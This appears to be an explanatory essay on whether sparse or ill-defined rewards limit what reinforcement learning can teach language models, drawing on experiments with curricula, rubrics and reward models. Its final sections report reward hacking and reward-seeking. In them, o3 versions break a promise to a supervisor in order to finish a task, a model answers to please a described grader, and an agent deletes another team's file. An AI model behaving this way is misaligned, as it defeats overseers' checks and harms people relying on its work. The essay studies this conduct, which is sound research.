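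When the switch appeared in one of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 learned it. When it appeared in one of 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL reduced the base model's already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually works and training kept reinforcing it. A rare skill can therefore get rarer during RL if a common alternative also earns rewards.

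Learning was nearly all or nothing. The games had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model didn't learn to switch to the alternative tool for any of the rules. It learned to do so for all nine in 53 runs and for some in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one" and applied it everywhere. The setting strongly favours such transfer, since the nine rules differ in little more than the names of the objects.

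Whether a run learned the switch depended on the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated this number from the base model before RL began. Across 400 runs, those with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning the switch. The chance was one in ten with 10 expected successful groups and nine in ten with 80.

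The number of groups with at least one success predicts the results better than the number of successful attempts. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little, because the first already points training towards the hammer. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 of 10 to all 10. Splitting one budget into eight fresh starts from the base model reduced the successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, because each restart threw away any progress the run had made.

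The result most relevant to the brake argument concerns the switch at one in 232, which no run had learned on the standard budget. When the researchers gave 20 new runs four or eight times as many attempts, 15 learned it, close to the 15.1 they had predicted from their count. In this world, the earlier runs failed because they had too few attempts, not because they were unable to discover the skill. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the standard budget for even odds of being learned.

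The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training method. The largest model had 85 million parameters, the language was a fixed template, and the researchers tested only GRPO and its variants. Some of the variants needed two to three times as many successful groups, and a formula fitted to all of them failed to predict settings outside its fitted range. An initial test of a real pretrained model with 7 billion parameters covered only single decisions, because the model couldn't play whole games reliably enough for RL. The rare action was also easy, since every model could already use a hammer and only had to use it at the right moment. A working exploit may require several steps that the model seldom gets right.

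### Thirty-five successes at different odds

Suppose, for illustration, that a large language model also needed 35 successful groups to learn some skill, and that the developer used groups of 16. The model would then need 16 × 35 / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶) attempts.

| Base model's success rate | Groups with at least one success | Attempts for 35 successful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | about 690 |
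| 1 in 100 | 15% | about 3,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 35,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | about 350,000 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the ten-step lock) | 0.0015% | about 37 million |

Improving the base model's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 cuts the attempts needed by a factor of about 90. The value of this reduction depends on the price of an attempt. If a computer can run and check each attempt for a cent, the total falls from $3,500 to $38, and neither sum would stop anyone. At a thousand dollars per attempt, it falls from $350 million to $3.8 million, which could decide whether a project happens. Pretraining therefore matters most for RL when attempts are expensive, because rare success is a much weaker obstacle when they are cheap.

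The calculation uses a fixed success rate, though the rate should rise as training starts to work. It also doesn't cover a rate of exactly zero, at which no budget is large enough to produce a success.

### Does RL add skills or only make them more reliable?

If RL can only reinforce successes that already occur, it may never take a model beyond what its base model could do with enough tries. Yue and colleagues argued for roughly this view in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that RL with automatically checked rewards improves a model's first answer but rarely lets it solve problems that the base model could not solve even with many samples.

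Researchers in this dispute measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They say RL "sharpens" a model when it raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k flat or lower for large k, and "expands" what the model can do when it raises pass@k for large k too.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found both patterns in the same model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained the copies on mathematics problems. Some copies went straight to RL, while others first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. On grade-school problems, RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Supervised fine-tuning greatly raised pass@32, and RL after it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

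They suggest that the order of training explains the difference. RL mostly refines a model that has already imitated solutions to the same questions, because it has little left to discover, while a model that has seen no solutions has to find its own. If so, some of the sharpening that others attributed to RL comes from the usual order of training.

A second explanation is that the two sides used different standards. Bansal and colleagues measured success within at most 32 attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and RL raises this to one in 10. The chance of solving it within 32 tries (pass@32) rises from 3% to 97%, which looks like a large expansion. But the base model already had a 99% chance of solving it within 5,000 tries, so by that standard RL added almost nothing. Both findings can be correct. The puzzle experiment suggests that the training budget is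 a third factor, since RL strengthened the old habit when it had too few successful groups and taught the new one only when it had more.

The distinction between sharpening and expanding has limited importance for the brake argument. Raising the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10 would matter a great deal to an attacker who gets one chance, even if it counts only as sharpening. An attacker who can test thousands of attempts privately might not need the increase, because the base model would already succeed often enough. Sharpening is reassuring only for skills whose success rate in the base model is so low that nobody could find a success by sampling.

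The experiments on mathematics also show that the content of pretraining can matter more than the size of the model. Direct RL helped less on harder, competition-style problems. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), an earlier account of the project, reports that it added 5 to 10 percentage points but never caught up with supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues then tried a model four times as large, which started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. They also added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining. The small model then gained substantially more from RL, and direct RL matched supervised fine-tuning. This is what one would expect if the obstacle was coverage. It also means that general improvements in models need not make RL more effective at a skill that their training text rarely includes.

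After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model answered about 2% of the grade-school problems correctly, and in favourable runs RL raised this to about 18%. Some runs from the earliest copies of the model hardly improved, even though their rewards during training looked nearly identical to those of the successful runs. Finding rewarded attempts was evidently not enough, since a model can earn rewards through superficial patterns that fail on new problems. These failures no longer occurred after about 10 billion tokens of pretraining. Mathematics, the only skill tested here, made up a fifth of the pretraining text, so a model may need far more text before RL works on a skill that is rare in it.

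### What falling pretraining loss says about rare skills

Developers track pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

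METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures within days. The figures come from OpenAI's tests of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

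The cause of the speedup is open to dispute. Commenting on the analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, so much of the jump is catching up. The measurement also has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the set of test code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the series. Even so, OpenAI's base models probably improved quickly in 2026.

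A lower loss is good evidence that a base model is better in general. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The test text was code, so the figures are probably more informative about skills close to programming, including parts of exploit development, than about biology or persuasion.

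The loss is an average, so it is much less informative about any one rare skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 involves the skill, and that the model's loss on those tokens falls by 1, which makes each of them 2.7 times as likely. The average falls by only 0.00001, far too little to notice beside a yearly change of 0.156. The average can also fall a long way while the rare tokens stay as unlikely as before. In the graph-reasoning experiments of Chen and colleagues, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's predictions were still improving on average.

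Capabilities can also keep growing while pretraining loss stays flat. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast among open-weight models as it did for the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A base model that has not improved may therefore still have enough coverage for better RL to build on.

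Sampling the base model on tasks that require a skill and counting the successes measures coverage of that skill more directly. In the mathematics experiments, the base model's pass@k was a good guide to how well the model did after RL. For very rare skills, though, this test needs many samples. If 10,000 attempts produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. With groups of 16, a model with that rate would produce 35 successful groups in about 117,000 attempts, which is only slightly more attempts than in a standard run of the key-and-hammer experiment.

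## Can easier practice tasks get training past zero reward?

Easier practice tasks can get RL started on a task that a model has never solved, if they teach a skill that the harder task also requires. Researchers have shown this in games, graph puzzles and mathematics. They have also found easier tasks that taught the model nothing useful or even slowed its learning. It is often hard to tell beforehand which tasks will help.

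### From backward curricula to AlphaProof

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, built a curriculum from one recorded game. At first their agent started each attempt just before the end of the recording, only a few moves from the last reward. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded player's score from that point on, their program moved the starting point a little earlier, until the agent was playing the whole game.

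Suppose a task has N steps with two choices at each, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. A learner that always starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps. A learner that works backwards from the reward only has to find one new choice at a time and then repeat choices it already knows, so its total grows with N². With N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million. Salimans and Chen confirmed both growth rates on a simple simulated task.

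Their recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge scored 71,500 points, and the trained agent scored 74,500, partly by picking up extra diamonds. But the agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated its last move a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on the Atari games Pitfall! and Gravitar. In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) independently developed the same idea and used it in large grid mazes and a four-player game called Pommerman. Both projects needed a demonstration and a way to restart the game from the middle.

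A chess program that began as a novice and played only grandmasters would lose every game, so it would never be rewarded for winning. In self-play, the program plays a copy of itself, so it wins about as often as it loses, and the copy improves whenever the program does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, it became stronger than the programs it was compared with in all three. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million.

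Self-play relies on a game with opposing sides and rules that decide who wins. A theorem has no opponent, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of other problems instead. Software had translated these into Lean, the language AlphaProof writes its proofs in, which lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how, for the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variants of the problem it was trying to solve and learned from those. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

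### Ten branches of length ten

AlphaProof combined many techniques, so it is hard to tell how much the practice problems contributed. Prakash and Buvanesh isolated the effect of practice problems in a much smaller experiment. Each of their problems describes a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of length ten leading out from a central point. The model receives a list of which points are connected and must write the path from the centre to the tip of a specified branch. It receives a reward of 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else. The base model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, never produced a correct path.

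The task is easier than a ten-step combination lock, because a model that chose a branch at random and followed it correctly to the tip would succeed one time in ten. The base model never succeeded, which suggests that it could not reliably follow a long branch. Training on shorter branches might teach it to do that.

Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four training methods on the hard graphs alone. Plain RL failed because every attempt in every group scored zero. The second method, VinePPO, gives credit to each step of an answer:

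1. Before and after each step, the model completes the answer several times (three in this experiment).
2. The share of correct completions is the "value" of that point in the answer.
3. The credit for the step is the value after it minus the value before it.

If one of three completions is correct before a step and two of three are correct after it, the step earns a credit of 1/3. The rewards look dense because every step gets a score, but all the scores depend on final successes. If no completion ever succeeds, every step earns 0 − 0 = 0.

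The third method, progress rewards, calculates the same difference but uses a second model, called a prover, to complete the answers. The original prover was the base model with four tries at each completion, so it failed too. Prakash and Buvanesh then substituted provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these, 50% to 60% of the steps received some credit, but the model in training still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers think the provers behaved too differently from the model for their credit to be useful. If so, a non-zero signal must also favour steps that the model can build on.

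The fourth method rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which is meant to encourage variety. When nearly every attempt fails, this method pushes the model very strongly away from its failed answers, and the output again turned into repeated characters. A heavier penalty for moving away from the base model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, which the base model could already solve about 20% of the time.

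Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to plain RL and changed only the training problems, mixing the hard graphs with equal numbers of easier ones.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard graphs? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Yes | The skill carried over to longer branches |
| Two branches of length five | No | The model often explored only two branches and then answered |
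| Five branches of length two | No | The model looked the answer up in the list and never learned to backtrack |
| All three kinds | Yes | The model learned every kind of graph in the mixture |

In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. It had learned shortcuts that worked only on the easy graphs. For instance, checking two branches is a complete search when a graph has only two, but usually misses the right branch when there are ten.

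The weaker of the two substitute provers is further evidence of transfer, because it solved about 65% of the hard graphs after training only on graphs with five branches of length five. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, since it is hard to predict which one will help. They tested this on only one model and one kind of problem, and leave open whether it holds for mathematics or programming.

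### Similar difficulty, different results

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) tests more cleanly whether the kind of practice matters as well as its difficulty. It adapts Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. It introduces a new text format for the factories so that no solutions could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. In the target puzzles, the factory had to accept a robot only if its tape contained a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

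Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate sets of similar difficulty. One set involved matching patterns of colours. The other involved reading the colours as digits and checking whether the resulting number was large enough. The model went on to master the target puzzles almost completely after training on the pattern set, but its success rate on the target puzzles stayed low after the number set.

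They also got past zero reward without a curriculum by first rewarding the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This reward was dense, unlike the step credits in the graph experiment, because a factory could pass some tests without passing them all. When they switched back to an all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. So if a model still succeeds occasionally, a long period of almost no reward is weak evidence that it cannot learn the task.

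On competition mathematics, adding easier problems made a model learn less from hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose 256 problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had failed in all 128 attempts. RL on these problems alone raised the share of correct attempts on them to 13.6%. The share reached only 8.2% when the researchers added 256 easier problems, and 2.2% when they added about a thousand. The model kept improving on problems it could already solve, at the expense of the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, the easy problem slowed learning of the hard one much more when the two were unrelated than when they were closely related.

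The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why these results seem to contradict the advice to mix in every level of difficulty. One search procedure solves both the small and the large star graphs, whereas two competition problems may have little in common. The base model also succeeded in 0.57% of attempts at Qu and colleagues' hard problems when the researchers retested it. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will fail 128 times in a row about half the time. Plain RL therefore had some successes to reinforce, and the easier problems competed with them, whereas on the star graphs there were no successes to compete with.

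A modern relative of the backward curriculum did help. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening part of a human-written solution, using the shortest opening from which it had succeeded at least once. They trained it on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. When the model attempted the original problems without help, the share of correct attempts rose to 15.5%, and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 32.9% to 42.5%. The help also prevented most of the damage from adding a thousand easier problems. Unlike Salimans and Chen, they did not have to move the starting point back during training. They think this is because the model often goes back over earlier steps as it reasons, so it also practises near the beginning of the solution.

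### Models that write their own practice problems

People supplied all the practice tasks in these graph, puzzle and competition experiments. In 2026, several groups had language models write the tasks instead. According to *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a useful practice task must be valid (a mathematics problem must be clearly stated, for example), and the model in training must sometimes solve it and sometimes fail. Checking validity takes little compute, but checking difficulty means having the model attempt the task many times.

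Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, made two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. The "teacher" wrote mathematics questions with answers, and the "student" trained on them briefly. They then tested the student on real problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts, and rewarded the teacher according to how much the student had improved. The teacher never saw the real problems.

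After training on the real problems alone, a student solved 9.6% of unseen hard problems from one collection within 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's questions raised this to about 19%. Quadrupling the attempts per problem instead added only 2.8 percentage points. The teacher itself had not become any better at solving the hard problems, so writing useful practice questions seems to be a partly separate ability from solving them. However, 128 ordinary problems written by people worked about as well as the teacher's.

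Teachers did worse when the researchers rewarded them only for writing questions of moderate difficulty. Their questions became much less varied, and one of three teachers trained this way wrote questions that helped students little or not at all.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar method for much longer, on 3,323 Lean problems. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already had extensive RL on Lean proofs. One copy, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler problem related to each unsolved one, and another, the solver, tried both problems eight times each. A third copy, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the new problem was. The conjecturer earned nothing if the solver always failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward was the solver's failure rate (0.75 for a problem solved in two of eight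 attempts) multiplied by the guide's score.

Plain RL never solved 1,346 of the original problems. The new method solved almost 10% of these after 8 million attempts. This comparison favors the new method a little, because plain RL had only 4 million attempts. But the new method ran for at least about 200 rounds and needed fewer than 80 to pass the highest solve rate that the researchers projected for plain RL.

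The researchers also tested what happened without parts of the method:

- Without the guide, the conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted statements, most of them several claims joined by "or". The solver could prove more of the new problems but fewer of the original ones.
- With neither the guide nor the unsolved problems to work from, the method did no better than plain RL.
- When the conjecturer did not learn, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote and ran short of useful practice.

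AlphaProof's variants came from a fixed model, so the last result suggests a limit to its approach too. The improved method was not fully automatic, because Bailey and colleagues had read generated problems from a long trial run and adjusted the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

### Conditions for a curriculum to work

A curriculum needs easier tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Easier versions of a silent combination lock don't help, because opening a five-step lock reveals nothing about the combination of a ten-step one. A curriculum may also fail on tasks that look learnable but are too far from anything the model can do. On a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles, Sun and colleagues' model got slightly better at passing individual tests but never solved a whole puzzle. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a method in which stronger models split a hard mathematics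 problem into as many as three easier ones. It discards any problem that none of those models can solve, so it can help a weaker model catch up but is less suited to problems that no model has solved.

The easier tasks also have to use the same skill as the hard one. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate practice on features such as gravity and moving containers. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these features, up from almost none before training. It still solved almost no problems that involved a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly. The model was much better at combining practised skills than at finding a new approach. This fits the idea that a model could put a sparsely rewarded skill together from parts.

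Finally, checking an attempt has to be fast, because curricula reduce the number of attempts needed but still leave it large. Salimans and Chen's agent trained on about 50 billion frames of play, and Bailey and colleagues' method needed millions of proof attempts, which Lean can check automatically. If each check took a day, 8 million checks would take about 22 years, even with a thousand running at once.

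The answers to practice tasks can be unreliable. Only about a third of the best questions from Sundaram and colleagues' teacher model came with a fully correct solution, yet student models still improved by training on them. But the researchers had chosen those questions by measuring how much students improved on real problems with known answers. Bailey and colleagues suggest that imperfect checking may be enough for self-play, since people often learn that way, but they tested their method only with Lean's exact checks.

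## What does a model learn when success is hard to define?

When success is hard to define, a model learns whatever raises the substitute score its developers chose. It usually learns part of the intended skill, along with tricks that earn points without it. In recent experiments on medicine and science, the mix of skill and tricks depended heavily on how accurate the grader was and how long training lasted.

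No program can check medical advice as exactly as Lean can check a proof. A developer can still score every attempt, so an ill-defined reward does not stall RL as a sparse one does. If a model writes 16 answers to a medical question and a grader marks them against a checklist, the scores might run from 0.3 to 0.7. GRPO then reinforces the above-average answers, so the model starts learning at once, with the risk that it learns the wrong behavior.

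### Reward models, rubrics and simulators

A reward model learns to predict how people would score an outcome, and developers use its prediction in place of the real score. People usually compare two answers at a time and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each answer a number, r, so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one people would pick. In the standard formula, the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), which is 73% when A's number is higher by 1 and 95% when it is higher by 3. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that developers rely on such models because having people check every training example is usually too expensive.

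A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues argue that reward models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that explicit criteria are a better guide. Rubrics can help even when an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematics, which checking only the final answer would miss.

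A simulator is a program that imitates the part of the world where the outcome would occur. *rbio1* used models of biological systems as simulators, and DreamerV3 practised inside its own model of Minecraft. Simulators mostly help with slow feedback, because somebody still has to decide what counts as success inside them. They can also be inaccurate, so a robot that practises in a simulator with the wrong amount of friction may learn to walk in a way that fails on a real floor.

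### Gains from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train 7-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They compared these with models trained on a simpler reward, in which the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

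The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the test, so part of the 31% gain may be skill at satisfying that grader. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, which leaves much less room for this.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

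| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

The rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as those written by humans, so a shortage of experts to write criteria need not delay this kind of training. But the model wrote better rubrics when it had a good answer to work from, and some tasks have no known good answer.

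### When the score rises and quality falls

Training too hard on a substitute for real quality can make the real quality worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is hard to measure because someone has to know the real quality at every stage of training, and human judgements are expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. The large reward model's scores rose at first and then fell.

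When they simply drew n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the real gain followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would typically write. The constant α is the initial rate of real improvement, and β is the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, keeping the top answer out of about 150 would give the largest gain, while keeping the top answer out of 24 million would be no better than taking one at random. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000. RL followed a slightly different curve that also rose and fell.

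Random errors alone would probably not produce this fall. If a score is real quality plus bell-shaped noise, optimising it still improves quality, but more slowly than it raises the score. If the noise varies as much as the quality, the real gain is half the apparent one. The fall therefore suggests another kind of error, such as a consistent bias that a model can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats each rubric grader's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. For the brake argument, this means that noise in a substitute score slows learning, and bias can also limit how much a model learns.

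Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results in the 2022 study, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. They found that the real gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d², a measure of optimisation effort. Effort helps until K reaches about log M, and beyond that point it risks over-optimisation. Returns on data diminish very fast. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

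This law is consistent with both sides of the debate over whether sparse rewards act as a brake. A developer with few comparisons cannot improve a model much by adding computing power, but can get most of the improvement that a far richer developer would. The experiments used a fixed set of comparisons and selected or reweighted answers from one model. Collecting new comparisons as a model improves might work better.

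### The same rubric with two graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on rubrics. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and varied only the grader, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the strong one. Three more advanced models from different companies served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel models rejected the credit.

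| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

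Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. For instance, they gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only hinted at a claim. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader in medicine just as much, so training a larger model did not solve the problem.

A stronger grader could not make up for gaps in the rubric either. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded answers for including something, which probably encouraged the model to include as much as possible.

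Developers have some defences. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability their model gave a good answer with and without the rubric in view. This measure needs no outside judge, and in all four main runs it peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out some of the criteria at random at each step, which makes any one flaw harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing the rubric before training starts.

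### Models that pursue the score

A model may also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It differs from reward hacking, which is satisfying a check without doing the task as intended. A model can reward-hack out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader.

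Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and the developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on documents in which they disagree. One copy learned from thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned from documents with the roles reversed. If the two copies then behave differently, in line with what the grader supposedly rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

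They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so its honesty depended on expecting a reward for it.

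Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader increased on average over the run, though on some tests the increase was small or uncertain. Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. On one measure of coding style, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The project's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes an example from the o3 run. When a prompt asked a late version for a random odd number but also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

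Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, tests agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The estimates are too imprecise to separate models with similar rates (the 95% range for a model might be several points wide), but imprecision cannot explain a gap of 62 points. Modern training evidently does not make frequent cheating inevitable.

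How often a model cheats also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026) tested six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Detecting cheating is also difficult, because it usually relies on human inspection or model judges. Efroni (2026) avoids this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

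These rates are weak evidence of how much real skill a model has. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the frequency did not consistently rise or fall with capability. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to exploit loopholes while their ordinary performance held steady or improved, so a model can learn both to cheat and to do the intended task in the same training run.

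### Is a roughly right score enough?

People who expect sparse rewards to slow the learning of dangerous capabilities can argue that training on a poor substitute for real success stops improving the skill long before the score stops rising. The weak grader in the rubric experiments is a good example, and the results from judges without the rubric suggest that even a strong grader may not be enough. Someone training a dangerous skill would then get a model that looks more competent than it is, and might not notice until the model failed.

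The opposing argument is that the real gains come early, so a developer can stop training once it has them. Even the model trained with the weak grader kept three quarters of its peak improvement on HealthBench. Graders also improve as general models do, without anyone working on the dangerous skill. The strong grader here was a freely available model, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with it removed the decline on HealthBench.

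For written answers in medicine and science, the evidence favours this second argument, at least for modest gains. The evidence is much weaker for skills whose success depends on what happens in the world. All of these experiments measured "real" quality with another model, a rubric or an exam, and none recorded whether patients recovered. If the models in a panel share a mistaken idea of good advice, training could reinforce the mistake while every score still went up. Survey answers are a similarly uncertain guide to whether persuasion lasts.

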